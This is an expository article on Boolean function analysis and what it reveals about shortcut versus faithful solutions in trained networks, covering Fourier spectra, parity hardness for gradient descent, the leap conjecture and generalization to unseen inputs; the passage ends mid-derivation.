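# What Boolean function analysis reveals about shortcut and faithful solutions in trained networks

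## Functions of bits, their spectra, and what counts as a shortcut

Boolean function analysis, a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science, studies functions of bits by breaking them into sums of simpler functions. Each function it studies takes a string of n bits and returns a single bit or a real number. Logic circuits compute such functions, as do two-candidate voting rules, which take one bit from each voter and return the winner. A neural network that takes bit strings as input also computes such a function, whatever happens inside it, so the same mathematics applies.

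Many different functions usually fit the examples a network learns from, so the network may not learn the one researchers wanted. The best-known early cases came from image classifiers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, described networks that recognised cows by the grass around them, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Such failures remain hard to diagnose in newer image models, according to *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), partly because the models can rely on features that people do not notice. Functions of bits are useful for studying this problem because researchers can write down both the function they wanted and the one the network learned, and compare the two term by term.

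### Every function is a sum of parities

Boolean function analysis usually writes the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. This turns exclusive-or (XOR) into multiplication, because the product of two ±1 bits is −1 exactly when the bits differ, which is when their XOR is 1. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on the subject, concedes that the notation is unnatural from the standpoint of logic.

A parity is the product of a chosen set of bits. Three bits have eight parities: the constant 1 (the product of no bits), the single bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, the pairs x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, and the triple x₁x₂x₃. The parity of a set S, usually written χ_S, is −1 when an odd number of the bits in S are −1, and +1 otherwise.

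Every function f of n bits has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of parities:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x)

This is the Fourier-Walsh expansion. The weights f̂(S) are the coefficients of f, and together they form its spectrum. Every f has such an expansion because, for any input a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 over all bits equals 1 when x = a and 0 at every other input. Multiplying each of these products by f(a) and summing over all a therefore gives f. Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct bits, because the square of a ±1 bit is 1. The expansion is unique because n bits have 2ⁿ parities, exactly as many as the values of f they must match.

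In practice nobody expands the brackets. A shorter formula gives each coefficient as an average, over all 2ⁿ inputs, of the function times the parity:

f̂(S) = average of f(x) χ_S(x)

The formula works because the product of two different parities is another parity, and any parity except the constant averages to zero, so all the other terms of the expansion drop out. When f returns ±1, the coefficient is the share of inputs on which f agrees with the parity minus the share on which it disagrees.

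Take the majority of three bits, which returns whichever value occurs at least twice. The first bit agrees with the majority on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on the two where both other bits oppose it, so its coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The same holds for x₂ and x₃. The triple x₁x₂x₃ agrees with the majority only on the two unanimous inputs, which gives (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. The pairs get zero: flipping all three bits reverses the majority and leaves every pair unchanged, so the contributions cancel. Hence

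Maj₃(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

On the input (+1, +1, −1), the bits sum to 1 and their product is −1, so the formula correctly gives (1 + 1)/2 = +1. On (−1, −1, −1), the sum is −3 and the product is again −1, so it gives (−3 + 1)/2 = −1.

Squaring the coefficients turns the spectrum into something like a budget. Parseval's identity is the equation

Σ_S f̂(S)² = average of f(x)²

For a function that returns only ±1, the right-hand side is 1. Majority, for example, has four coefficients of size 1/2, whose squares sum to 1. The squared coefficient of a parity is its weight. The total weight is 1 for every ±1 function, but its distribution across parities can differ between functions.

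### Measures of complexity

The crudest measure of a function's complexity is its degree, the number of bits in the largest parity with a nonzero coefficient. Three-bit majority and the parity x₁x₂x₃ both have degree 3, although majority looks simpler. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares functions by their degree profile, which keeps more of the spectrum. The profile lists the total weight at each degree, highest degree first, so majority has profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) and three-bit parity has (1, 0, 0, 0). Profiles are compared entry by entry from the left, and majority counts as simpler because 1/4 is less than 1.

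For a ±1 function, the influence of a bit is the share of inputs on which flipping that bit changes the output. O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, describes it as the probability that one voter's vote makes a difference in an election. In a three-way majority, a vote matters only when the other two split, which happens half the time. A bit's influence also equals the total weight on parities that contain it, which for x₁ in majority is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If the function returns +1 and −1 equally often, the influence equals the share of the output's variation that depends on the bit. A function that depends on only a few of its bits is called a junta. For example, the majority of three bits in a fifty-bit input is a junta, and the other 47 bits have influence zero.

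Adding up the influences gives the sensitivity, the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output. Each parity of size k contributes its weight to k different influences, so for ±1 functions

sensitivity = Σ_S |S| f̂(S)²

where |S| is the number of bits in S. Majority comes to 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 3/2. A direct count confirms it, since the two unanimous inputs have no decisive bits and the other six have two each, twelve in all across eight inputs.

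Noise stability measures how consistent a function's output is when many bits may change at once. Draw an input x at random, then make a noisy copy y by keeping each bit with probability ρ and replacing it with a fresh random bit otherwise. The noise stability of f at ρ is the average of f(x)f(y), which equals Σ_S ρ^|S| f̂(S)². The noise multiplies each parity's contribution by ρ for every bit the parity contains, so high-degree weight shrinks the most. At ρ = 0.8, each bit has a one-in-ten chance of flipping. The majority of three then has stability 0.728 and returns the same answer on x and y with probability 0.864. For three-bit parity, the figures are 0.512 and 0.756.

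| | Single bit x₁ | Three-bit majority | Three-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Degree profile (degrees 3, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Influence of x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 3/2 | 3 |
| Noise stability at ρ | ρ | (3ρ + ρ³)/4 | ρ³ |

The gap in sensitivity between majority and parity is modest for three bits but widens quickly as the number of bits grows. The parity of 101 bits has sensitivity 101, because flipping any bit changes the output, while the majority of 101 bits has sensitivity of about 8.

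A function can also be simple by one measure and complex by another. The logical AND of ten bits has degree 10, the highest possible, but it differs from a constant on only one input in 1,024, and its average sensitivity is about 0.02. Nearly all its weight is on the constant term, and the small remainder is spread over all the other terms. Calling a function "simple" because of its spectrum therefore means little without specifying the measure.

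### When the training data leave room for another function

The intended function is the rule that the designers want the network to compute on every input, including inputs absent from training. A faithful solution is a trained network that computes this function on every input. A shortcut is a different function that agrees with the intended one on all or most of the training data but differs elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues remark that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and this also applies to functions of bits, since nothing in the mathematics singles out the one the designers had in mind.

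Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, state the problem in terms of truth tables, which list the output for every possible input. Training examples fill in some of the rows, and the rest are what logic designers call "don't-care" entries. Any function that matches the filled rows is a completion of the table, and with u empty rows there are 2ᵘ completions that return ±1. Logic-minimisation software fills the empty rows with whatever makes the formula more compact, which is sensible if those inputs will never be used but produces a shortcut if they will.

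Abbe and colleagues work through a small case. The intended function is the majority of three voters, but in the training data voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. Six of the eight inputs can occur, and they make up the seen domain; the other two, (−1, −1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1), are the unseen domain. On every seen input at least one of x₁ and x₂ is +1, so the product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero there. One can add any multiple of that product to the majority function without changing a single training label. Adding x₃/2 times the product cancels the triple x₁x₂x₃ and leaves

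g(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

which has degree 2 where majority has degree 3. Several kinds of network tend towards low-degree fits like this one.

On the unseen inputs, g returns +1 for (−1, −1, +1), where the majority is −1, and −3 for (−1, −1, −1), where the sign is right. The sign of g follows the rule "voter 3 wins, unless voters 1 and 2 both vote +1", which is wrong on one row in eight, and that row never appears in training. The squared coefficients of g add up to 2 rather than 1, because g does not always return ±1. Taking the sign brings back a triple term with coefficient −1/4, so a network's raw output and its final yes-or-no answer can have different degrees.

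A shortcut like g is right on every input that can occur in training, so exposing it requires inputs from the unseen domain. Neither more training data nor a held-out test set of any size from the same source will reveal it.

Other shortcuts fit most of the training data and fail on the rest. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies these shortcuts with datasets whose inputs are split into "core" bits, "spurious" bits and irrelevant bits. The label is always a fixed function of the core bits. A second, simpler function depends on the spurious bits and agrees with the label more often than chance, because each training input is drawn with probability λ from the inputs where the two functions agree and with probability 1 − λ from those where they disagree. The minority fraction, 1 − λ, is the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. In one set-up,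 the label is a parity of ten bits, the spurious function is a parity of four other bits, and λ is 0.9. A network that computed only the four-bit parity would score 90% in training, but 50% on uniformly random inputs, where the two parities agree exactly half the time.

This case differs from the three voters in the evidence available. When λ is below 1, every input has some chance of occurring, and with enough data only the intended function fits every example. The training set contains counterexamples to the shortcut, though perhaps few, and the open question is whether and how fast training responds to them. A network can also fit a finite sample by computing the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. When λ reaches 1, there are no counterexamples, and the choice between the two functions depends entirely on the learner's inductive bias.

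### Right outputs and right steps

A faithful solution as defined here need only get the outputs right, though people also use "faithful" in a stronger sense, for a network that reaches its answers through the right intermediate steps. One can compute the parity of three bits by multiplying x₁ and x₂ and then multiplying by x₃, by starting with x₂ and x₃ instead, or by looking up the answer in an eight-row table. All three procedures have the same outputs and therefore the same spectrum.

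Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) point out in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* that task performance cannot distinguish between solutions that fit the same data, whether they are flat (straight from input to answer) or layered (through intermediate quantities). Looking inside the network does not necessarily reveal which solution it uses either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute XOR and tested each of its possible subnetworks. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and most of these could be interpreted as logic gates in many different ways.

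A spectrum can therefore verify at most a network's outputs, not the steps that produce them. That is enough when we only need correct answers on the task's 2ⁿ inputs. The steps matter more when somebody wants to reuse part of the network for another task or predict what it will do with longer inputs.

### Why researchers use bits, and what bits leave out

In a Boolean task, the experimenter chooses the intended function and can check a network against it on every possible input. Ten bits have 1,024 possible inputs and twenty have about a million, few enough for a computer to run through in moments. In the experiments of *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026), a model counts as an exact match only if its answer is correct on every row of the truth table. Those experiments also train on every row, so they show whether a method can capture a function at all, but not what it would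 do on unseen rows.

Checking every input is much easier than checking every function. Three bits allow 256 ±1 functions, four allow 65,536 and five allow more than four billion. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) treats listing them all as impossible for five or more bits, and samples functions by tossing a fair coin for each row of the truth table. Functions drawn this way have almost no structure. Flipping one input bit changes the output about half the time, so their sensitivity is close to n/2, and their weight is spread thinly over all the parities. Results averaged over them may be a poor guide to the orderly functions that designers usually want.

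Parities also let the experimenter set the degree of both functions and the strength of the correlation, and vary one while holding the others fixed. Qiu and colleagues complain that earlier datasets for studying spurious correlations were put together ad hoc, which made it hard to justify claims about how complex the spurious feature was.

Bits can represent any data a computer stores, so Zhang and colleagues argue that modelling everything as Boolean loses almost nothing. This is a less convincing argument for applying measures such as sensitivity to that data. O'Donnell's 2008 tutorial lists two hallmarks of a problem suited to these tools: distance in bit flips matters, and the inputs are uniformly random. If a pixel is stored as a number from 0 to 255, flipping its top bit changes the brightness by 128 and flipping its bottom bit changes it by 1, yet sensitivity counts each as one flip.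 A greyscale image of 28 by 28 such pixels has 6,272 bits, which is far too many to enumerate every possible input.

Uniform inputs are a strong assumption even on three bits. In the voting example, the average of majority times x₁ over the six seen inputs is 1/3, while the true coefficient is 1/2. The parities x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated under uniform inputs but correlated on these six, so the averaging formula no longer isolates a single coefficient. Ghoukasian and Kratsios define influence for arbitrary input distributions, which helps, but influence then depends on the distribution as well as the function. If only the two unanimous inputs ever occurred, no single flip would change the majority, so all three bits would have zero influence even though the majority depends on all of them.

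Méloux and colleagues warn that toy networks on toy tasks "differ drastically" from large language models, but add that anyone who expects the difficulty to vanish at scale should show why. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended function is mostly impossible to formalise for complex problems, which is why we use machine learning for them. We could estimate parts of a network's spectrum on such a problem, but would have no intended spectrum to compare it with.

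## Which functions gradient descent can and cannot find

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training algorithm computes how fast the error on some training examples changes as the weight increases, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The list of these rates, one per weight, is the gradient. Gradient descent may never find a function that the network can represent perfectly, because the gradient can contain almost no information about which way to move the weights. Parities are the standard example, and the Fourier-Walsh expansion shows why.

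### Why parities are hard

Suppose the intended function is the parity χ_S of an unknown set S of k bits out of n, the inputs are uniformly random, and training minimises squared error. Write f(x) for the network's current output and g(x) for the derivative of that output with respect to one particular weight. The loss is the average of ½(f(x) − χ_S(x))², and its derivative with respect to that weight is

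average of f(x)g(x) − average of χ_S(x)g(x)

The first term does not involve S, so it is the same whichever parity produced the labels and just pushes the network's outputs towards zero. The weight's update depends on the target only through the second term, which is the averaging formula for a Fourier coefficient. It equals ĝ(S), the coefficient on S of the network's derivative.

Parseval's identity limits how large these coefficients can be, since the squares of all of them add up to the average of g(x)². There are C(n,k) parities of k bits, the number of ways to choose k bits from n, so the average of ĝ(S)² over those parities is at most

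(average of g(x)²) / C(n,k)

For n = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700 parities, so the typical signal is at most 1/402 of the derivative's typical size. For n = 50 and k = 10 there are about 10.3 billion, so the limit falls to 1/101,000, about 250 times smaller, even though the input has half as many bits.

Real training estimates these averages from a finite number of examples. With B examples, the sampling error is roughly 1/√B times the derivative's typical size, so a typical signal is distinguishable from the error only when B is about as large as the number of parities. That requires about 160,000 examples in the first case and 10 billion in the second.

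Gradient descent fails because it uses only averages over the examples, which carry far less information than the examples themselves. A wrong parity matches the label of a random example half the time, so with forty examples there is less than a 1% chance that any of the 10 billion wrong candidates fits them all. Finding the right one also takes little computation. In 0/1 notation, each example is a linear equation about which bits belong to S, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, solves the system from little more than n examples.

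In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved a general version of this bound. For any collection of N mutually uncorrelated target functions, the variance of the gradient across the collection is at most G²/N, where G² bounds the mean squared size of the derivatives of the network's output. The bound holds for squared error and common classification losses, and for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not help. They also trained networks on random parities of n bits, using one hidden layer of 10n units, which is enough to represent any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the variance bound to collections of functions that are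 only almost pairwise independent.

### Statistical queries

Theorists knew of this obstacle long before deep learning. A statistical query is a request for an average over the data, such as how often the third bit equals the label, and the answer may be wrong by up to a fixed tolerance. In a 1998 paper, Michael Kearns proved that no algorithm restricted to such queries can efficiently learn the class of all parities. In 1994, Avrim Blum and colleagues related the difficulty of learning a class to the number of nearly uncorrelated functions it contains. A gradient is a list of averages, so these results apply to gradient descent whenever its gradients are only approximately correct.

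The proof works by counting how many candidate parities each query can rule out. Suppose answers may be off by 1% of a query's typical size. By Parseval, a query can have coefficients above that threshold on at most 10,000 parities. For all the others, an answer that ignores the target is within the tolerance. A learner given that answer makes the same next move whichever of those other parities is the target, so each query rules out at most 10,000 candidates. With 100 bits and no limit on the size of the parity, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, so the learner needs about 10²⁶ queries.

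For ten-bit parities of 50 bits, the same count gives a bound of only about a million queries, and a network with a thousand weights makes that many in a thousand steps. The bound alone therefore does not rule out learning these parities. But the network would need each weight to test a different group of parities at every step, and ordinary random starting weights are not arranged to do so.

The bound doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which works with individual examples, but a few wrong labels are enough to make that method fail. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that researchers believe every algorithm needs time growing as n to a power proportional to k when the labels contain even a little noise. Several cryptographic schemes rely on that belief.

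### Staircases and the leap

A parity is hard because no smaller part of it correlates with the label. Compare x₁x₂x₃ with

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both functions depend on the same three bits and have degree 3. The second is a staircase, meaning that each term adds one bit to the previous term.

To see the effect on training, take one neuron that computes σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where σ is a smooth curve and every starting weight has size about 1/√n. The term x₁x₂x₃ sends w₁ a signal proportional to w₂w₃, which is about 1/n. Picking out a signal that small against sampling noise takes about n² examples. (Averaging over all parities suggested something closer to n³, but weights attached to relevant bits get more than an average share of the signal.)

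The staircase also contains x₁ by itself, which gives w₁ a signal that does not shrink with n, so w₁ grows almost immediately. The signal from x₁x₂ to w₂ is proportional to w₁, which is no longer small, so w₂ grows next. The signal from x₁x₂x₃ to w₃ is proportional to w₁w₂, which is also large by then.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised this with a quantity they call the leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any single term introduces, when the function's terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase above has leap 1 and the three-bit parity has leap 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because the last term introduces four new bits. Majority of three has leap 1, because its single-bit terms introduce all three bits one at a time before the three-bit term.

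Their main conjecture concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, in this case one new example. They expect an ordinary fully connected network to need about n^max(L−1, 1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to learn a function with leap L and a fixed number of relevant bits. Each step updates n weights per neuron, so the total time is about n^max(L, 2), which is n² for the three-term staircase and n³ for the three-bit parity.

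| Function | Degree | Leap | Conjectured SGD steps | Examples a kernel method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 | n | at least n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | n² | at least n³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 3 | n² | at least n⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 6 | n⁵ | at least n⁶ |

(All entries in the last two columns leave out constant factors.)

The last column is for kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. How hard a function is for them to learn depends on its degree. A staircase doesn't help them, because they cannot change their features after finding the first bit.

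One experiment in the 2023 paper trained a network of 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs. The target was x₁ plus the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The test error fell in steps separated by long plateaus. The network learned one more term at each drop, and the plateaus were longest before the terms that introduced the most new bits.

The general claim is still a conjecture for functions of bits. The same three authors settled most of the leap-1 case in 2022, for very wide two-layer networks. The 2023 proof handles larger leaps, but with Gaussian inputs instead of bits, a restricted family of targets, and a training procedure that fits one layer at a time and caps the weights. The conjecture excludes a small set of functions whose coefficients happen to cancel. It also assumes that the target depends on few bits. This assumption matters because a target can have a small leap and still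 contain a large parity. Suppose a target contains every relevant bit as a separate term and a parity of a large subset of them. Its leap is 1, because the single-bit terms reveal which bits matter, but the network must still learn the large parity on those bits.

### Changing the loss

The leap as defined so far applies to squared error. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) builds on the fact that the label appears in a squared-error gradient only multiplied by some function of the input. Averages of such products are called correlational queries. A general statistical query can apply any function to the label before multiplying, which sometimes makes learning much easier.

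One of Joshi and colleagues' examples is the sum of the four three-bit parities of four bits:

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄

At the start, every term introduces at least three new bits, so the correlational leap is 3 and learning takes on the order of n³ queries. But y equals 4 only when all four relevant bits are +1. An algorithm that looks only at the examples labelled 4 will find four bits that are always +1, while the irrelevant bits average to zero. So with general statistical queries, the leap is 1 and about n queries are enough.

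Gradient descent can get this advantage by switching the loss to absolute error, |f(x) − y|. The gradient then depends on whether the label is above or below the network's output, which is not a simple multiple of the label, and the paper proves that absolute error always matches the general statistical-query leap. The advantage disappears for labels of ±1, because any function of a ±1 label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. The correlational and general leaps are then equal, and no choice of loss makes a parity easy to learn.

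The paper's bounds assume worst-case errors in the answers, which are harsher than the sampling noise of real training. But the paper also checks the theory against SGD on very wide two-layer networks, and finds that the functions learned in about n steps are those with leap 1, as defined for the chosen loss.

### When the target is one particular function

The counting argument shows that any given algorithm fails on some parity. The hard parity need not be a particular one, such as the full parity (the product of all n bits), because a designer could initialize the network to compute that function. Ordinary networks still struggle with the full parity, and explaining why requires assumptions about how they are initialized.

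Random starting weights usually treat all the input bits alike. If so, a neuron's expected squared correlation is the same with every k-bit parity, and by Parseval it is at most about 1/C(n,k) if the neuron's output is of ordinary size. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, define a network's initial alignment with a target as the largest expected squared correlation between the target and any one neuron before training. They prove that if the alignment shrinks faster than every power of 1/n, then noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network of polynomial size makes essentially no progress in polynomially many steps. The theorem requires padding the input with irrelevant bits, slightly more than n of them in order of magnitude. It rules out learning parities whose size grows in proportion to n, but not three-bit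 parities, whose alignment shrinks only as 1/n³.

Alignment is more practical than most quantities in this area because researchers can estimate it from labelled examples without knowing the target's formula. In the paper's experiments, low alignment was generally associated with low final accuracy, including in convolutional networks, which the theorem does not cover.

Noise stability gives a related bound. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, considered a target that returns +1 and −1 equally often, padded with as many irrelevant bits as it has inputs. They measured error so that a network which always outputs zero scores 1/2, and proved that after t steps of noisy gradient descent the error is at least

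1/2 − M × (noise stability)^(1/4)

Here M grows with the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the network, and falls as more noise is added to the gradients. If each bit flips with probability 0.1, a k-bit parity has noise stability 0.8ᵏ. For M = 1,000, the bound rules out learning parities only when k is at least about 137. The bound confirms that functions sensitive to noise are hard to learn, but it is far too weak to explain failures at thirty bits.

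The symmetry argument doesn't cover the full parity, because there is only one parity of all n bits and so no others to average over. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that the full parity is still hard to learn. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, with Gaussian starting weights and a little Gaussian noise in each gradient step. Such a network can represent a parity of k bits exactly with k + 1 hidden units. But for any fixed parity of enough bits, the loss stays exponentially close to that of a useless network unless the number of steps, or some other parameter, is exponentially large.

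The derivative of a ReLU unit is a step function, which works like a weighted vote over the input bits, so the gradient's signal depends on the Fourier coefficients of weighted votes. If all 101 input bits have equal weight, the step function's coefficient on the full parity is about 0.04, which would make a usable signal. Shoshani and Shamir proved that when the weights are random Gaussians, the typical coefficient is below 0.00001. The starting weights therefore matter a great deal, and earlier work had shown that a network can learn the full parity efficiently if its starting weights are all exactly equal in size.

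The proof requires an unusual loss that rewards correlation with the label, chosen because it keeps the distribution of the weights symmetrical. It also requires the parity's size to exceed 72 times a logarithm involving the network's width, the input length and the number of steps, which in ordinary settings means hundreds of bits. The theorem is therefore better at explaining the nature of the difficulty than at predicting the parity size at which it begins.

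### Slow progress on sparse parities

Networks do learn parities when only a few bits matter. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of k bits hidden among n, with k from 2 to 4 and n equal to 10, 20 or 30. They varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the starting weights and the loss. In every combination, at least one learning rate reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs, except that a small transformer and networks that could only just represent the parity needed batches of 16 or more. The number of steps grew as n to a power proportional to k, close to the lower bound for statistical query algorithms. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reaches that bound with a variant of SGD that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

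In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose sharply to 100%. SGD would produce similar curves if it wandered at random until it found the answer, but Barak and colleagues found several pieces of evidence against this explanation. Random search sometimes succeeds at once, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even with different data. Training also finished sooner when fewer bits mattered, which would not be expected of a random walk through the weights, since nothing in the starting weights favours functions of few bits.

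They proposed instead that SGD makes steady progress that the accuracy does not show. In a neuron, the gradient for a weight on a relevant bit depends on a Fourier coefficient on k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, it depends on a coefficient on k + 1 bits, which is typically smaller by a factor of about n. The relevant weights therefore grow slightly faster than the others throughout the plateau. Accuracy improves only when all k of them are large, because fewer than k of the relevant bits carry no information about the label. For an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions together, the paper proves that continuous-time training spends nearly all its time with an error rate of at least 49%, even though the weights improve throughout.

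This makes it harder to judge from the loss curve what a network will eventually learn. A flat curve may mean that the gradient contains nothing useful, or that the network is most of the way through finding a new set of bits.

### Where the hardness results stop

SGD can learn parities on a network designed for the purpose. Abbe and Sandon proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that SGD with small enough batches learns parities in polynomial time from carefully chosen starting weights that contain no information about the target. With a batch size of one, the gradient can carry information about a single example instead of an average over many, so a network built to work like a general-purpose computer can store the examples and run Gaussian elimination on them.

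*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that how small the batch must be for SGD to do more than statistical queries depends on ρ, the precision to which the computer rounds gradients. If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If it is much larger than log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, SGD can do no more than statistical queries. With gradients accurate to 0.001 and 100 input bits, the first limit is 125 examples and the second is in the millions. Many real training runs use batch sizes between these limits, where neither result applies. The networks in these proofs are also very different from the ones people train, so the results are better read as a limit on what can be proved than as a way to learn parities.

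A second difficulty is that statistical queries allow adversarial errors, while SGD's errors come from random sampling. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) list problems on which SGD does better than the query model predicts, including some versions of sparse prediction and of estimating a matrix from noisy data. They then prove lower bounds for plain SGD with no added noise, which recover much of what the query model predicted without its least realistic assumption, adversarial errors. When the network's first layer is barely aligned with the directions that matter, sampling noise swamps the signal and the weights move almost like a random walk, which in many dimensions rarely finds a particular direction. Two-layer networks trained this way cannot learn periodic functions, which are continuous analogues of parities, from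 polynomially many examples. For a broader class of targets, the bound has the same form as the leap conjecture, with n raised to one less than a measure of how well hidden the target is.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that training on parities need not get stuck in bad local minima, points where every small change makes the error worse. They studied tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of model that combines its inputs through a tree of multiplications and can represent any parity. In these models, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights for its function is also a global minimum. They verified this theorem in the proof checker Lean. Parities are still hard for these models because training can run into extremely flat saddle points. Near one half-learned solution for an n-bit parity, moving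 a small distance r can reduce the loss by at most about r to the power n/2, which is around 10⁻²⁵ for 50 bits and r = 0.1.

These results apply to networks trained from scratch on labelled strings, usually with uniformly random inputs and a target chosen to be as difficult as possible. A language model trained on text about linear algebra might solve the same problem by carrying out Gaussian elimination. Biased inputs or well-ordered examples can also remove the difficulty. According to *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025), most functions of a few bits have leap 1 once each bit has its own random bias. Real tasks probably resemble staircases more often than parities, since deep learning succeeds on so many of them, but nobody has measured the leap of a task such as recognising cows.

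### Which of two functions comes first

The leap can also affect whether a network learns a shortcut. When two functions fit the training data, gradient descent usually learns the one with the smaller leap first, which is not always the one with the lower degree.

Suppose the intended function is the majority of five bits, the shortcut is the parity of three other bits, and the training data include only inputs on which the two agree. The shortcut is simpler by degree, since the parity has degree 3 and the majority has degree 5. But the majority has leap 1 and the parity has leap 3, so the theory predicts that training finds the intended function first. Each of the majority's bits correlates with the label individually, with a coefficient of 3/8, while no one or two of the parity's bits give any information about the label. Keeping only the inputs where the functions agree does not change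 this, because each group of bits, taken separately, is still uniformly random, and the label's correlation with the parity of any set of bits is the sum of the two functions' coefficients on that set.

More often, gradient descent learns the shortcut faster. For the ten-bit parity and four-bit shortcut of Qiu and colleagues, the leap conjecture predicts that learning from an n-bit input takes about n⁹ steps for the intended function and about n³ for the shortcut. With 50 input bits, there are about 45,000 times as many ten-bit parities as four-bit ones. The shortcut's errors hardly slow its learning, because a function that matches 90% of the labels still has a correlation of 0.8 with them.

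Some parts of a single function can likewise be easier to learn than others. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) studies a kernel method that repeatedly adjusts how much each input bit counts, and defines the largest part of a target that lies within a given leap. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₆, the part within leap 1 is the first three terms. The method learns that part with slightly more than n examples, but needs closer to n² to learn the last term, which introduces two new bits at once. With too little data, the learned function could include the first three terms and omit the last.

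Learning the shortcut first matters most when the shortcut fits every training example. Once the network computes it exactly, the squared error and its gradient are both zero, so further training on the same kind of data changes nothing. If the shortcut gets some examples wrong, those examples still produce a gradient, and the network may move away from the shortcut.

The leap does not always distinguish between solutions that fit the training data. In the three-voter example with two unseen inputs, the majority and its degree-2 alternative both contain single-bit terms for every voter, so both have leap 1. If training favors one of them, the reason must be something other than how many bits the network has to learn at once.

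## Which function a network learns where it has no data

In 2023, Abbe and colleagues proposed a way to study which function a network learns when neither the training data nor the leap determines it, as in the three-voter example. They call it generalization on the unseen. The experimenter divides the inputs into a seen and an unseen domain, trains a network on the whole seen domain until it makes no errors there, then measures its error on random inputs from the unseen domain.

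Networks usually fail for a mixture of reasons, such as being too small to represent the intended function, stalled training, or too small a sample. If a network fits every seen input, none of these applies, and any remaining failure comes from which function it learned among those that fit the seen inputs equally well. The data contain no information about the unseen outputs, so there is no reason to expect that function to be the intended one. The aim is to predict which function the network will learn.

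### How the fitting functions differ

If two functions both fit the seen domain, their difference is zero on all of it. Adding every function that vanishes on the seen domain to the intended function f therefore gives every possible fit. In the voting example, the vanishing functions are the multiples of (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). In general, a seen domain may need several polynomials v₁, …, vₘ to describe it, and the fits are

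f + Δ₁v₁ + … + Δₘvₘ

where each Δ can be any function of the bits. This leaves a lot of freedom. With 15 input bits and one forbidden combination of two of them, 8,192 inputs are unseen, and a fit can take any value on each.

The smallest useful example is XOR, which in ±1 notation is the product x₀x₁. Suppose the two bits are never both −1 in training. Then, as in the voting example, (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) is zero on the seen domain. Multiplying out the brackets gives

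1 − x₀ − x₁ + x₀x₁ = 0

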